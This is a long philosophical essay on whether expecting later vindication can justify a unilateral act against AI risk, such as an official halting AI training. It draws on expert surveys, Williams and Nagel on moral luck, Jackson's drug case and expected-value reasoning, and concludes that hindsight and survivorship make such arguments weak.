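# Can Later Vindication Justify High-Stakes Unilateral Action on AI Risk?

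## What does it mean to act alone and be vindicated later?

Some researchers think that future artificial intelligence (AI) could escape human control and kill or permanently disempower humanity. Others find this very unlikely, and governments have not agreed on what to do about it. Some people, companies and states have considered drastic steps of their own, such as stopping research, racing ahead of less careful rivals, closing other people's laboratories, or even breaking the law. Someone who takes such a step without the consent of the people it affects may admit that they cannot prove their case today but expect later events to show that they were right. Whether that expectation can justify acting now is partly a question about AI and partly an old question in moral philosophy and decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain.

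Suppose an official in a country with several leading AI companies has an emergency power to halt all large AI training there for six months. (Training is the long computation that produces an AI model.) She can do this on her signature alone, and no court reviews the order until the six months are over. She believes that one of the systems now in training may be the first that nobody can control. Most of her colleagues disagree, but she is sure that later generations will thank her.

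Powers of roughly this kind are plausible. In a May and June 2026 survey covered in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median AI expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. A halt to all large training runs would go much further.

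### Acting alone

Someone acts unilaterally when they do something that has large effects on others, without the agreement of the people it affects or of others equally well placed to decide. A group can act alone in this sense. A cabinet of twenty ministers, or a company with five thousand staff, acts unilaterally if nobody outside it agreed. The official's order is unilateral even though it is lawful, and even if she consulted every AI company in the country before signing it, because consulting people does not mean they agreed. Calling an action unilateral does not imply blame. A hotel guest who smells smoke and sets off the alarm empties the building without asking anyone, and almost everyone in it would want him to.

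A person can act alone by doing something or by blocking something. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, define a "unilateralist situation" as one in which each member of a group can undertake or spoil an initiative whatever the other members do. In their example of undertaking, any of twenty technologically advanced nations could cool the Earth by releasing sulfate aerosols. Nineteen decide against it, one goes ahead, and the temperature falls for all of them. Spoiling is possible when a project needs everyone's cooperation, because one refusal can stop it. For example, any of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council can veto a resolution. In 2011 the United States vetoed one that condemned Israeli settlements, saying it would hinder peace talks.

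The official acts alone by undertaking something when she signs her order. She could also act alone by spoiling something, for example if thirty governments had drafted a joint halt that required every signature and she withheld her country's. That would deprive the other twenty-nine governments of their halt, just as her order changes the climate for the nineteen nations, even though refusing can feel more modest because it leaves the world as it was. Bostrom and colleagues treat the two forms as mathematically equivalent, with only the sign reversed. Both are open to what they call the unilateralist's curse, the tendency for a harmful act to happen too often when any one of several well-meaning people can do it alone.

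### Three things "vindication" can mean

A person who says "time will prove me right" may be predicting that their act will leave the world better than it would otherwise have been. They may instead mean that the danger they acted on will turn out to have been real, or that people will later endorse what they did.

Someone who acts alone can be right about the danger, bring about a good outcome, or win later approval without achieving the other two. Suppose a mayor orders everyone out of a town because he thinks a wildfire will reach it by nightfall. At noon the wind changes and the fire turns away, so his belief was false. That evening a gas main explodes under the empty high street. It would have killed dozens of people if they had stayed, so the outcome was good. The townspeople, angry about the wasted day, vote him out of office. Thirty years later a local historian works out how many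 lives the evacuation saved, and the town puts up a statue of him. The town's opinion of him has reversed, although the facts about the fire and the gas main have not changed. The mayor could also have been right about the danger and brought about a terrible outcome, if the fire had come and caught the line of cars on the only road out.

The official's case is harder to interpret than the mayor's. Whether her halt had a good outcome depends on what would have happened without it, which nobody can observe. The six months that followed would have been quiet whether she had averted a disaster or none had been coming. Approval is much easier to observe, but people can approve of or condemn an act for mistaken reasons.

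### Judging the choice, the result and the person

We judge a choice ex ante by what the person could have known when making it, and ex post by what happened. The gas main counts only ex post, because the mayor could not have known about it. Judging him by what he could have known is stricter than judging him by what he knew. If one telephone call to the weather service would have told him that the wind was about to change, that change counts ex ante even though he did not call.

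Where probabilities are available, the standard tool for judging ex ante is expected value. One lists the possible outcomes, multiplies the value of each by its probability, and adds up the results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that averting a catastrophe counts as +100 and that a needless halt counts as −5, for lost wages, stalled research and delayed medicines. If the official's halt has a 10% chance of averting a catastrophe and is otherwise needless, its expected value is

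0.10 × 100 + 0.90 × (−5) = 10 − 4.5 = +5.5.

By this standard she should sign, although nine times out of ten she will have stopped a whole industry for nothing. A choice can be good ex ante and still be very likely to look bad ex post. If the chance of catastrophe were 3%, the sum would be 3 − 4.85 = −1.85, and she should not sign, although in three cases out of a hundred signing would have prevented a catastrophe. The break-even point is just under 5%. It would be lower for anyone who thinks a catastrophe is more than twenty times as bad as a needless halt, as many people would if the catastrophe were extinction.

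Judging the act, as above, is separate from judging the person, though people often mix the two when they say someone was "proved right". Justifying an act means showing that it was right, or at least permissible. Excusing someone means accepting that the act was wrong but denying that they deserve all or any of the blame. The mayor, for example, has an excuse if the fire service sent him the wrong map. A person can also be praised for an act that had no justification, since we can admire someone's courage in giving up a career for a conviction we think foolish. So even if later generations thank the official, they may be thanking her for her courage, which leaves open whether she was entitled to sign. Philosophers also disagree about whether results beyond a person's control can properly change any of these judgements, a problem they call moral luck.

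### Why AI risk is a case of deep uncertainty

The official's calculation needed a probability. Decision theorists call a situation one of risk when the probabilities can be calculated, as in roulette, or estimated from long records, as insurers do for house fires. Under deep uncertainty, the probabilities are unknown or disputed, and the list of possible outcomes may be too. People can still assign a number, but no agreed theory or record of past cases supports it.

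Estimates of AI catastrophe fit that description. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), one of the largest surveys of its kind. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction, or of similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, was 5% or 10% depending on the wording of the question. Individual answers varied widely. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) re-examined the 1,321 answers to one of the wordings and found that they ran from 0% to 100%, with the middle 90% between 0% and 70%. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts about a somewhat different event, an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The median expert put the chance of this happening by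 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a figure far above all these medians when he told a newspaper columnist that the columnist had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI.

The surveys may overstate how much risk researchers see. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey because, he argued in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the framing of its questions promotes the idea of an existential threat. If many others declined for the same reason, the medians are too high. Grace and colleagues checked for this sort of bias and found that most groups they compared had responded at similar rates. That is some reassurance, but people with Dietterich's opinions may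 still have been more likely to refuse. Even if the medians are too high, that hardly suggests that the field agrees about the risk.

Better surveys would probably not close the gap, because polling cannot resolve the causes of the disagreement. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, traces it to how hard it will be to give very capable systems the goals their makers intend, whether a system with the wrong goals could overpower humanity, and what people will do in the years before such a system exists. He thinks it is too early for Yudkowsky to be confident or for the sceptics to declare victory. The official would get more consistent answers if she asked AI systems. Kauk put the same question to 241 language models, and the middle 90% of them gave estimates between 3.5% and 15.8%. But he thinks the models are probably repeating what people have already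 published, so their agreement gives her little new evidence.

She also needs to know whether a halt would help, and informed people disagree about this too. In a 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked researchers which speed of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity. About 35% chose a slower pace, 27% the current one and 39% a faster one. Opinion may have shifted since then. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. But favouring a slowdown does not mean favouring a halt by one country alone. Grace and colleagues told respondents to assume that any change of speed would affect all projects equally, whereas the official's order would stop only those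 in her own country.

That difference could be decisive. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that American laboratories and policymakers fear a slowdown by the United States alone would hand the lead to China. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies warned that AI development might outrun human control. They asked for an international effort to build the tools for slowing it, partly because competition pressures every company and country not to slow down alone. People who share the official's fears may also disagree about whether her remedy would work. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* describes an earlier debate whose participants all thought AI was dangerous but disagreed about whether a pause would make things better or worse.

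The official's calculation therefore omits the chance that her halt causes a catastrophe, for example by passing the lead to a less careful laboratory abroad. If that chance is 6%, and the chance that the halt averts a catastrophe is still 10%, the expected value becomes 10 − 6 − 4.2 = −0.2, and the calculation no longer supports signing. Nobody can say with any authority whether the chance of causing a catastrophe is 1%, 6% or 20%.

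### The argument under test

The official reasons like this:

1. If the halt succeeds, it will have been right to order it.
2. I expect the halt to succeed.
3. So I may order it now.

A company that builds a dangerous system first, to keep it out of worse hands, could make the same argument, and so could a person who sabotages a data centre. The argument is attractive partly because its first step sounds like common sense, since few people would tell someone who had just saved the world that they should not have done it.

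Much depends on what "succeeds" means. If the official means that the halt will leave the world better off, she is comparing the outcome with what would have happened without the halt, which she will never observe. If she means that her belief about the runaway system is true, the halt could still be the wrong response to it. If she means that people will approve, she is forecasting opinion. The steps also differ in timing, because "right" in step 1 is a judgment someone makes after the result is known, while "may" in step 3 is a permission she needs on the day she signs. Only step 2 connects them, and it is her own forecast, which most of her colleagues do not share.

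## Can a good outcome make a risky choice right?

The official begins by claiming that her halt will have been right if it succeeds. This conflicts with a principle most people also accept, that luck has no place in moral judgement. If two drivers are equally careful and a child runs out in front of only one of them, we do not think that driver is the worse person. Immanuel Kant gave this idea its classic form in the eighteenth century, when he wrote that a good will that achieved nothing, through sheer misfortune, would still shine like a jewel. It follows from this principle that an act that would deserve condemnation after a bad outcome still deserves it after a lucky good one.

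Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel challenged Kant's idea at a symposium in 1976, in two papers that share the title "Moral Luck". Their papers are probably the best support in moral philosophy for the official's first step, though neither supports it as fully as she needs.

### The painter who had to succeed

Williams imagines a painter he calls Gauguin, without claiming to follow the real Gauguin's life. This Gauguin cares about his wife and children and knows they will suffer if he leaves. He goes to Tahiti anyway because he thinks he can only really be a painter there. Nobody can foresee whether he has the gift. Williams argues that only success can justify such a choice. If Gauguin fails, he did the wrong thing and has no basis for thinking he was justified, a basis he would have if he succeeded. Lang (2018), in *Gauguin's lucky escape*, points out how careful this wording is, since having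 a basis for thinking one was justified is less than being justified.

Williams tries to find a rule that Gauguin could have applied before leaving his family. A rule that lets great artists leave their families would not have helped, because Gauguin did not know whether he was a great artist. A rule that covers anyone convinced of being one would reward obstinacy and self-delusion. Williams thinks it is even worse to require that the conviction be reasonable, since he cannot see what would make it reasonable in such a case.

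The official could try the same rules. A rule that permits her to halt training if the halt will prevent a catastrophe is useless to her when she has to decide, and one that permits a halt by anyone convinced that it will would cover every fanatic with the power to order one. Requiring reasonable conviction sounds less absurd in her case than in Gauguin's, because she has experts to consult and evidence to show them, and we normally expect officials to meet such a standard. But this rule judges her ex ante, by how well she weighed the evidence, so it gives the same answer whether the halt succeeds or fails. She doesn't need later vindication if she meets the standard, but if the evidence is too thin for anyone to meet it, she has to wait for the outcome, as Gauguin does.

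### Which successes and failures count

Only some failures would show that Gauguin was wrong. Suppose he is injured on the voyage and can never paint again. His family has suffered for nothing, but he will never learn whether he had the talent. Williams calls this an extrinsic failure, which leaves Gauguin without a justification but does not prove him unjustified. If he instead painted in Tahiti for years and turned out to be mediocre, the failure would be intrinsic and would refute the project itself.

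The cause of an intrinsic failure can lie partly in other people. Williams's second example is Tolstoy's Anna Karenina, who leaves her husband and son for her lover Vronsky and finds that she needs more from their life together than it can give. Williams would count the failure of her project as intrinsic if Vronsky had killed himself, but not if he had died in an accident, because the accident would have ended the project without refuting it.

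Success can also come from outside the project. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* imagines an eccentric critic who makes a mediocre Gauguin's work famous, and suggests that Williams would have to call this Gauguin neither justified nor unjustified. The mayor who evacuated his town is in much the same position, because the gas explosion had nothing to do with his reason for ordering everyone out. So even for Williams, a good outcome can justify a choice only if it comes about through what the person was betting on. For the official, this means that the system she feared must have been dangerous and her halt must have stopped it, and six quiet months would not establish either.

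### Why success matters so much to Gauguin

Williams's explanation depends on regret. A lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own feels what Williams calls agent-regret, which a passenger in the same cab does not feel. The driver may want to make amends, and hearing that an insurance company had paid the family would not make him feel better. People will rightly try to console him, but they would have doubts about a driver who was consoled too easily.

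Williams accepts that we judge most ordinary decisions in hindsight mainly by how well we deliberated. Someone who chose carefully but was unlucky finds nothing to learn from the case and would choose the same way next time. Gauguin's decision is not one of a series of similar decisions. If he succeeds, his life gets much of its meaning from the decision, so he cannot regret it at the deepest level, whereas if he fails, he has only the regret. In *Luck and Identity*, Dan-Cohen says the decision shaped who Gauguin became, which is why a successful Gauguin could not coherently wish it undone.

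All this concerns how a person sees their own life. It might help the official judge whether she could live with having signed, but it is hard to see how it could show anyone else that she was entitled to sign. Even for the person who chose, a lack of regret proves little. Lang cites the philosopher R. J. Wallace's argument about a girl who has a child at fourteen, when she is too young to give him a good start. She can foresee that she will love him and be unable to regret having him, but that does not make having him at fourteen the right decision. Lang also imagines a Gauguin who paints for decades with little success and then decides that it was worthwhile anyway. His regrets disappear because he has changed his mind about what counts as success. An official whose halt had prevented nothing could lose her regrets in the same way, by deciding afterwards that it had at least made people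 take the danger seriously.

### The family's complaint and the trustee

Williams also says that success gives Gauguin no right to have his family accept his justification. He compares political decisions that had what he calls a moral cost. The rest of us may approve of what a politician did and be glad of the result, but the people whom the politician cheated, used or injured do not have to approve. Williams thinks it patronising to tell them that they are too close to see the whole picture. Their complaint remains just even after everyone else has accepted the justification. Rosell, in *Un postimpressionista pels mars del sud*, suggests that Gauguin may be able to justify his choice to himself and to those who are grateful for his paintings, but perhaps never to his family.

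The official could reply that her case is different, because Gauguin's family got nothing out of his paintings, whereas the people harmed by her halt would be among those it saved. Williams has an example that fits this reply closely, which he mentions in passing while explaining why a person who gambles with their own goods has nobody to answer to. He says that a trustee is not entitled to gamble with infants' money, even if the infants would receive all the winnings, and that "success itself will not remove, or start to remove, that objection".

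The trustee need not have been careless for the objection to apply. It is enough, on Williams's account, that he chose a high-risk strategy, including one he would have been perfectly entitled to follow with his own money. Nor does the bet have to be a bad one. Suppose, with invented figures, that the fund holds £100,000 and that the trustee stakes all of it on a bet with a 60% chance of doubling the money and a 40% chance of losing everything. The expected value is

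0.60 × £200,000 + 0.40 × £0 = £120,000,

which is £20,000 more than he started with. He wins, and pays every pound into the fund. The infants are richer, and their trustee has still abused his position. He had no authority to run that risk with that money, and winning did not give him any. The official's own calculation came out positive at first, and by itself that would not answer this objection either.

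Taking a risk on behalf of everyone seems to mean doing what the trustee does: staking what belongs to other people and saying it is for their good. Gauguin, by contrast, stakes his own life along with his family's welfare, and the life he hopes to win is his. The official's legal power to order a halt makes little difference, because a trustee also has the legal power to move the money. In one respect the official is worse placed than the trustee. Infants cannot be consulted, so somebody has to decide for them, but most of the people her halt would affect are adults who could be asked and might refuse, though future generations are more like the infants.

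One weakness of the comparison is that a trustee can usually put the money somewhere safe, while the official may have no safe option. If she is right about the systems now in training, leaving them alone is also a gamble with other people's lives. A trustee who learns that the bank is about to collapse ought to move the money, and nobody would call that gambling. His reason is what he has learned about the bank, and he has that reason when he acts, whether or not the bank then fails. The official's case is harder because most of her colleagues have looked at the same systems and think they are safe. A duty of caution does not make clear what she should do, but it also gives her no reason to think that a good outcome would settle whether she had the authority to act.

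### Nagel's revolutionaries

Nagel is closer to the official's claim than Williams is, because he asks what anyone may think about a person whose act depended on luck, while Williams asks mainly what Gauguin can think about himself. Nagel starts from what philosophers now call the control principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004, revised January 2025) formulates it as the claim that we can assess people morally only to the extent that what we assess them for depends on factors under their control. Two people who differ only in their luck should therefore get the same assessment.

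In practice, people judge a risky choice partly by its outcome. Nagel's essay, which appears in full in McCracken and Stanley's *Responsibility and Moral Luck*, describes a driver who has neglected to have his brakes checked. He will blame himself slightly if nothing happens, and far more if a child runs into the road and he cannot stop in time. The law punishes attempted murder less than murder, even if the victim survived only because a bird flew into the path of the bullet.

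Nagel then discusses political decisions made under uncertainty. The Decembrists were Russian officers who led their troops in revolt against Tsar Nicholas I in 1825. Nagel says they would be heroes if they had established a constitutional government, but because they failed, they bore some responsibility for the terrible punishments their soldiers suffered. If the American Revolution had ended in bloodshed and harsher repression, Jefferson, Franklin and Washington would still have made a noble attempt, but they would also have had reason to blame themselves for the suffering of their fellow colonists. Nagel adds that peaceful reform might eventually have worked, so it is uncertain what would have happened without a revolution.

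Nagel's third political case is Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister who signed the Munich agreement of 1938 and so let Hitler take the Sudetenland from Czechoslovakia. Nagel imagines that a heart attack had killed Hitler soon after his troops occupied the region. Chamberlain would have betrayed the Czechs just as completely, he says, but people would not now think of Munich as a moral catastrophe. Luck could have changed how much harm followed, but the wrong to the Czechs was complete when Chamberlain signed. Like Gauguin's family, they would have a complaint whatever happened later.

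The passage most useful to the official is about someone who launches a violent revolution against an authoritarian regime. Nagel says this person knows that failure will make them responsible for a great deal of useless suffering and that success will justify them. He immediately adds that history cannot justify every action afterwards, because some things are "so bad in themselves, or so risky" that no result could make them all right. In a note he calls Maurice Merleau-Ponty's *Humanism and Terror* (1947), which discusses justification by history, fascinating but morally repellent.

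How risky an act is does not depend on how it turns out, so Nagel's exception means that an act must pass a test based on its risks beforehand before its outcome can count in its favour. Nagel does not say how much risk is too much, but any limit would presumably rule out some gambles with the lives of everyone on Earth. The official's halt may be one of them, since it has some chance of causing the catastrophe it is meant to prevent. She can answer that doing nothing is even riskier. That may be true, but it is a claim about the risks she faced when she signed, so she would have to defend it in the same way whether the halt succeeded or failed.

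Nagel's support for the view that success justifies a choice is also weaker than the revolutionary example suggests. He finds the control principle as convincing as the cases that violate it. Applied consistently, the principle undermines much more than judgements about results, because nobody fully controls their own temperament or the situations that test them. He regards the conflict between the principle and the cases as a paradox that in a sense has no solution, so citing him in support of the view presents only one side of it.

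### Does luck change what we know, or what people deserve?

Many philosophers deny that moral luck exists. A common explanation for why it seems to exist is that results change only what we know about a person. We rarely know how determined an attacker was, and his success is some evidence that he meant to kill. These philosophers argue that if we were sure two attackers had the same intentions and resolve, we would blame them equally even if only one succeeded. Some experiments suggest that people who compare such pairs directly do tend to blame them equally. On this view, a successful halt might be slight evidence of the official's good judgement, but it would not improve the decision she had already made.

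Defenders of moral luck find this explanation inadequate. Michael Moore, a philosopher of law, observes that we resent people more when they cause harm and feel guiltier when we cause it ourselves. He thinks the best explanation for these feelings is that people who cause harm deserve more blame. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes a different objection, that the earlier explanation does not extend to luck in character. If someone is dishonest by bad luck, there is no deeper fact about them for the luck to reveal or hide. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to remove luck from morality altogether, but it matters less here because the official's argument depends on luck in results.

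David Enoch offers a way to judge choices without waiting for their results. In his example, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a basketball coach must decide who takes the last shot in a tied game. Whether she chooses rationally depends on the players' chances of scoring at that moment, not on whether the ball goes in. Enoch argues that moral assessment can work the same way. He adds that we have reason to want such assessments, because how well someone acted in the circumstances they faced predicts their future conduct better than one result does. Critics reply that people often do predict from past results, rationally or not, but this describes people's habits and doesn't undermine Enoch's comparison between rational and moral judgement.

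### Answering for more, without having done worse

Another way to deny moral luck is to distinguish how much a person is responsible for from how blameworthy they are. Michael Zimmerman says that an assassin who kills is responsible for a death and an assassin who misses is not, but that both may be equally blameworthy. Margaret Urban Walker, whose defence of moral luck McCracken and Stanley also reprint, thinks this distinction is only verbal. She objects that if being to blame for a death adds nothing to being to blame for negligence, then Zimmerman is describing only blame for negligence.

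Matt Talbert's more recent argument supports Zimmerman's side. Suppose two assassins shoot the same victim. In one version either bullet would have killed him, and in another it took both. Theories of causation disagree about whether each assassin contributed more to the death in the first version or the second. Talbert finds it implausible that we must settle that dispute before we can say how blameworthy the assassins are. He argues that if their contribution to the outcome doesn't affect their blame, the outcome doesn't either. The official would run into the same dispute if she wanted credit for preventing a catastrophe, since other people's precautions might have prevented it too.

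Walker herself thinks people are responsible for more than they control. We would think badly of a driver who admitted negligence but dismissed the resulting death as bad luck. She is especially alarmed by the thought of people denying responsibility for such results in a technologically advanced society, where the actions of a few can affect huge numbers of strangers. Her critics respond that people who deny moral luck can still accept a strict duty to keep the risk of harm low.

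If Walker is right, the official has more to answer for when the halt goes badly, but that doesn't give her permission to order it. Much of the debate leaves the question of permission open because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, it is mainly about responsibility, praise and blame, which are separate from whether an act is right. A drunk driver who gets home without hitting anyone has less to answer for than one who kills a pedestrian, but he was still wrong to drive. Michael Otsuka accepts that results can increase blame, but only for someone who had enough control to avoid blame entirely. A reckless person who is lucky escapes the additional blame but is still at fault for the recklessness. Luck seems able to make a wrong act right only in cases like Nagel's revolution, which Nagel himself says are harder to explain than cases of negligence.

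### Justified to whom?

Nagel also argues against Williams that if success shapes Gauguin's deepest feelings about his decision but does not let him justify it to others, this shows only that his deepest feelings need not be moral. Williams replies that a justification can be moral even if some people still have a complaint, as the political cases show. He adds that his Gauguin takes a risk within morality, because he cares about what he has done to his family and will have nothing to weigh against it if he fails.

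Lang considers six accounts of what could justify Gauguin and finds problems with all of them. If the value of the paintings justifies him, it should not matter whether bad luck on the voyage or a lack of talent prevented them. If self-fulfilment justifies him, he could be justified even if he painted badly. The most promising reading is that success gives him a new outlook from which he can endorse his choice. But a defender of ordinary morality can say that this Gauguin is still open to moral judgement and just no longer cares about it as he once did. In a later postscript, Williams conceded that morality, in the strict sense, excludes luck, and argued that it is therefore not the most important kind of value. This does little to help the official, since she wants to show that she may impose a halt on other people, and they will probably want a moral justification.

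The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects Williams's starting point. It distinguishes whether an action was justified from the activity of justifying it later. Whether Gauguin was justified depends on what he had reason to believe when he left about his talent, his family's prospects and whether he needed to go to Tahiti. If he had never painted and merely felt he had greatness in him, relying on luck would count against him, however well things went.

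Rosell considers a similar Gauguin, who becomes a great painter after leaving home with no reasonable sign of talent, and finds it very odd to call him justified. He compares this case to the Iraq war. If Iraq became a democracy and the attacks there stopped, many people would say this justified the invasion, and many Iraqis might be grateful. But Rosell thinks that in one very important respect the decision was already justified or unjustified when it was made, though he admits that it is hard to say exactly what that respect is. He does not conclude that outcomes are irrelevant to moral assessment, because people deliberate in order to succeed and it would be strange if success then counted for nothing.

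### What the believer in moral luck still grants

Robert Hartman accepts more moral luck than most. In an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, three would-be killers have the same plan. One sneezes and cannot pull the trigger, one fires but a bird intercepts the bullet, and one kills her target. Hartman holds that the one who sneezed is less blameworthy than the one whose bullet hit the bird. By analogy, he argues, the one whose bullet hit the bird is less blameworthy than the one who killed. Critics answer that the sneeze makes no difference to blame, which would remove the basis for the analogy. But even if Hartman is right, the successful killer deserves the additional blame only because her bullet reached its target, so nobody can say whether she deserves it while the bullet is still in the air.

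The same is true of favourable verdicts. Williams says that Gauguin cannot apply the justification when he chooses. Nagel says that the later verdict follows from a conditional one, which anybody could state in advance. The official can therefore say before she signs that if the halt prevents a catastrophe it will have been right, and that if it causes one she will share the responsibility. Her colleagues can say the same. They disagree with her about which of these will happen, and neither has happened when she signs.

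## Can expecting to be proved right justify acting now?

The official cannot know how her halt will turn out before she signs it, but she can say she expects it to turn out well. People have to act on expectations all the time. The philosopher Frank Jackson described a doctor who does so and chooses correctly, even though she is certain that another choice will turn out to have been better.

### Jackson's three drugs

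Jackson published the case in 1991, and Mason's *Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness* (2013) quotes it in full. Jill is a physician whose patient, John, has a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug A is very likely to relieve it but will not cure it completely. One of drugs B and C will cure him completely and the other will kill him, but Jill cannot tell which is which.

Jackson gave no numbers, so suppose that relief is worth 70, a complete cure 100 and John's death −1,000. Suppose too that drug A is certain to bring relief and that B and C are equally likely to be the cure. Drug A is then worth 70, while B and C each have an expected value of

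0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−1,000) = 50 − 500 = −450.

Jill should clearly prescribe A, even though she knows that one of the other two drugs would be worth 30 more for John. Anyone who later finds out which one it was will be able to show that she could have done better. To have any chance of avoiding that, she would have to guess between the other two and accept a 50% chance of killing John.

Philosophers describe the case with two senses of "ought". The objective "ought" refers to whatever act would be best, whether or not anyone can know it. If B is the cure, Jill objectively ought to prescribe B. The subjective "ought" depends on the information she has. Given that information, she should prescribe A, even though she knows that doing so is objectively wrong.

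Mason also distinguishes what is "subjectively" right, meaning what a person sincerely believes to be right, from what is "prospectively" right, meaning what a reasonable person would choose in the same position. She imagines an officer, brainwashed by years in the army, who orders a court martial because he really thinks it is his duty. We might say that he did the right thing in the subjective sense and still think the order was a bad one. The official's sincerity could likewise make signing subjectively right. But to show that she may sign, the official has to show that signing is prospectively right, which matches the ex ante standard of what she could have known.

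Her argument depends on conflating these senses, because "right" in its first step is objective and "may" in its conclusion is prospective. Jill's case shows that an act can be certain to fail the objective test and still be the one to choose, so passing that test cannot be what makes a choice permissible at the time.

Some philosophers still defend the objective "ought". Fred Feldman discussed a case like Jill's in 1986 and insisted that the right thing to do is whatever would actually be best. Mason disagrees with him but admits that the example alone does not refute him. Judith Jarvis Thomson took a similar view of a case retold in Kiesewetter's *What kind of perspectivism?* (2018). Billy comes home at nine, as always, and flips the switch in his hallway. Through coincidences nobody could have predicted, this releases a flash of electricity next door that burns his neighbour Alice. Thomson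 held that Billy was morally obliged not to flip the switch. T. M. Scanlon and others think he was permitted to, since he could not have known.

Even if Thomson is right, Billy had no way to act on his obligation, and hardly anyone would blame him for failing to. The official would be in the same position, obligated either to sign or not to sign but unable to tell which. The objective "ought" is useful afterwards. If Jill discovers that blood type determines which drug is the cure, she can say that drug B would have been right for John and treat her next patient better.

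### A bad bet that will probably be vindicated

The official might accept all this and appeal to probability. She does not claim to know that the halt will succeed, only that it probably will. Suppose that by vindication she means that the act turns out better than not acting would have done. A gamble with a 90% chance of gaining 10 and a 10% chance of losing 200 then has a 90% chance of vindication, and its expected value is

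0.90 × 10 + 0.10 × (−200) = 9 − 20 = −11.

Mason opens her paper with a gamble of this kind. A driver approaches a familiar junction in the middle of the night, when there are few other cars. If she speeds through without stopping, she could get home in time to send an email before the London stock exchange opens and perhaps save many people a lot of money. On almost any night she would get through safely and the investors would be grateful. But there is a small chance that she would hit a car she had not seen, and at that speed people would probably die.

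A good bet can have the opposite profile. An engineer who thinks there is a 5% chance that a dam will burst tonight can order everyone out of the valley. If the dam bursts, the evacuation is worth +1,000, and if it holds, the evacuation costs 20. The expected value is

0.05 × 1,000 + 0.95 × (−20) = 50 − 19 = +31.

He should give the order, even though nineteen times out of twenty he will send people out at night for nothing. The probability of vindication is a poor guide because it counts every success and every failure equally, regardless of size.

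The official's figures are more like the engineer's than the driver's. In her first calculation, the halt had a 10% chance of averting a catastrophe and an expected value of +5.5. On those figures she should not expect the halt to succeed, so the second step of her argument is false, but signing is still the better bet. If the halt instead had a 90% chance of preventing some moderate harm and a 10% chance of handing the lead to a reckless laboratory that then caused a disaster, the second step would be true, because she could confidently predict success, yet she would still have good reason not to sign.

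### Weighing the verdict by what is at stake

She can fix this by weighting each possible verdict by how much the act gains or loses. A halt that averts a catastrophe would then count for far more than one that only wastes six months. But the average of those weighted verdicts is the expected value she has already calculated. If it is positive, she has a reason to sign, and expecting a favourable verdict, weighted by the stakes, gives her no further reason.

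A rule of probability theory makes this exact. If a person expects to revise an estimate sensibly as evidence comes in, the average of her possible future estimates, each weighted by its probability, must equal her present estimate. In symbols,

E[ E(V | K) ] = E(V),

where V is the value of acting compared with not acting, K is whatever she will have learned by the later date, and E stands for the expected value.

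Suppose the official knows that an inquiry will examine the halted systems a year from now. She thinks there is a 25% chance that it will find something alarming and raise her estimate that the halt averted a catastrophe from 10% to 34%. There is a 75% chance that it will find nothing much and lower her estimate to 2%. The average is 0.25 × 34% + 0.75 × 2% = 10%, the figure she started with. With a catastrophe averted worth +100 and a needless halt −5, as before, the halt would look worth +30.7 after an alarming report and −2.9 after a reassuring one. Taken together,

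0.25 × 30.7 + 0.75 × (−2.9) = 7.7 − 2.2 = +5.5.

This is the value she calculated without considering the inquiry. If she expects the average to be higher, either she has made a mistake or she has evidence she has not yet used. In the second case, she should raise her estimate now.

Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, discusses a closely related rule that derives from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen. If you reasonably expect to hold a certain degree of belief in the future, and expect that degree of belief to be reasonable and your evidence to be no worse than it is now, you should hold it already. You should treat your future self as an expert, because it would be strange to know what an expert will tell you and still believe something else.

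The official might say that thinking about future verdicts is at least easier than calculating expected value. Feldman shows how hard that calculation is in *Actual Utility, the Objection from Impracticality, and the Move to Expected Utility* (2006). He returns to Jill and points out that a real doctor in the United States could prescribe any of at least 24,000 drugs, in various doses and combinations, which gives her millions of options. Each has thousands of possible outcomes, and she would need a value and a probability for every one. He concludes that expected value is even harder to work out than actual value.

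He is right that nobody can carry out the full calculation. But forecasting a verdict does not avoid that problem, because the verdict depends on the same outcomes, and the official would also have to guess how later people will assess them. In practice, she and Jill can each consider only the few possibilities that matter most. That is enough for Jill to rule out drugs B and C, but it may not be enough for the official, whose probabilities are in dispute.

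### When failure leaves nobody to judge

The averaging rule covers every future the official might face, including those in which nobody is left to make an estimate. Suppose someone releases a technology that has an 80% chance of bringing benefits worth +100 and a 20% chance of killing everyone. Even if extinction counts as only −1,000, the expected value is

0.80 × 100 + 0.20 × (−1,000) = 80 − 200 = −120.

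Every verdict on this gamble will come from people who survived it. They will have the benefits, and they will be correct to say that it turned out well. The average of their verdicts is +100, which leaves out the −220 from the futures in which nobody is left to give one.

So the person who releases the technology can predict with complete confidence that history will never condemn the result. That prediction would be just as certain if the chance of extinction were 1% or 60%, so it can't help distinguish a reasonable risk from a reckless one. If humanity took five such gambles in a row, it would have about a 33% chance of surviving them all (0.8^5), and the survivors would look back on five successes out of five. They might take this as proof that the people who had worried each time were alarmists.

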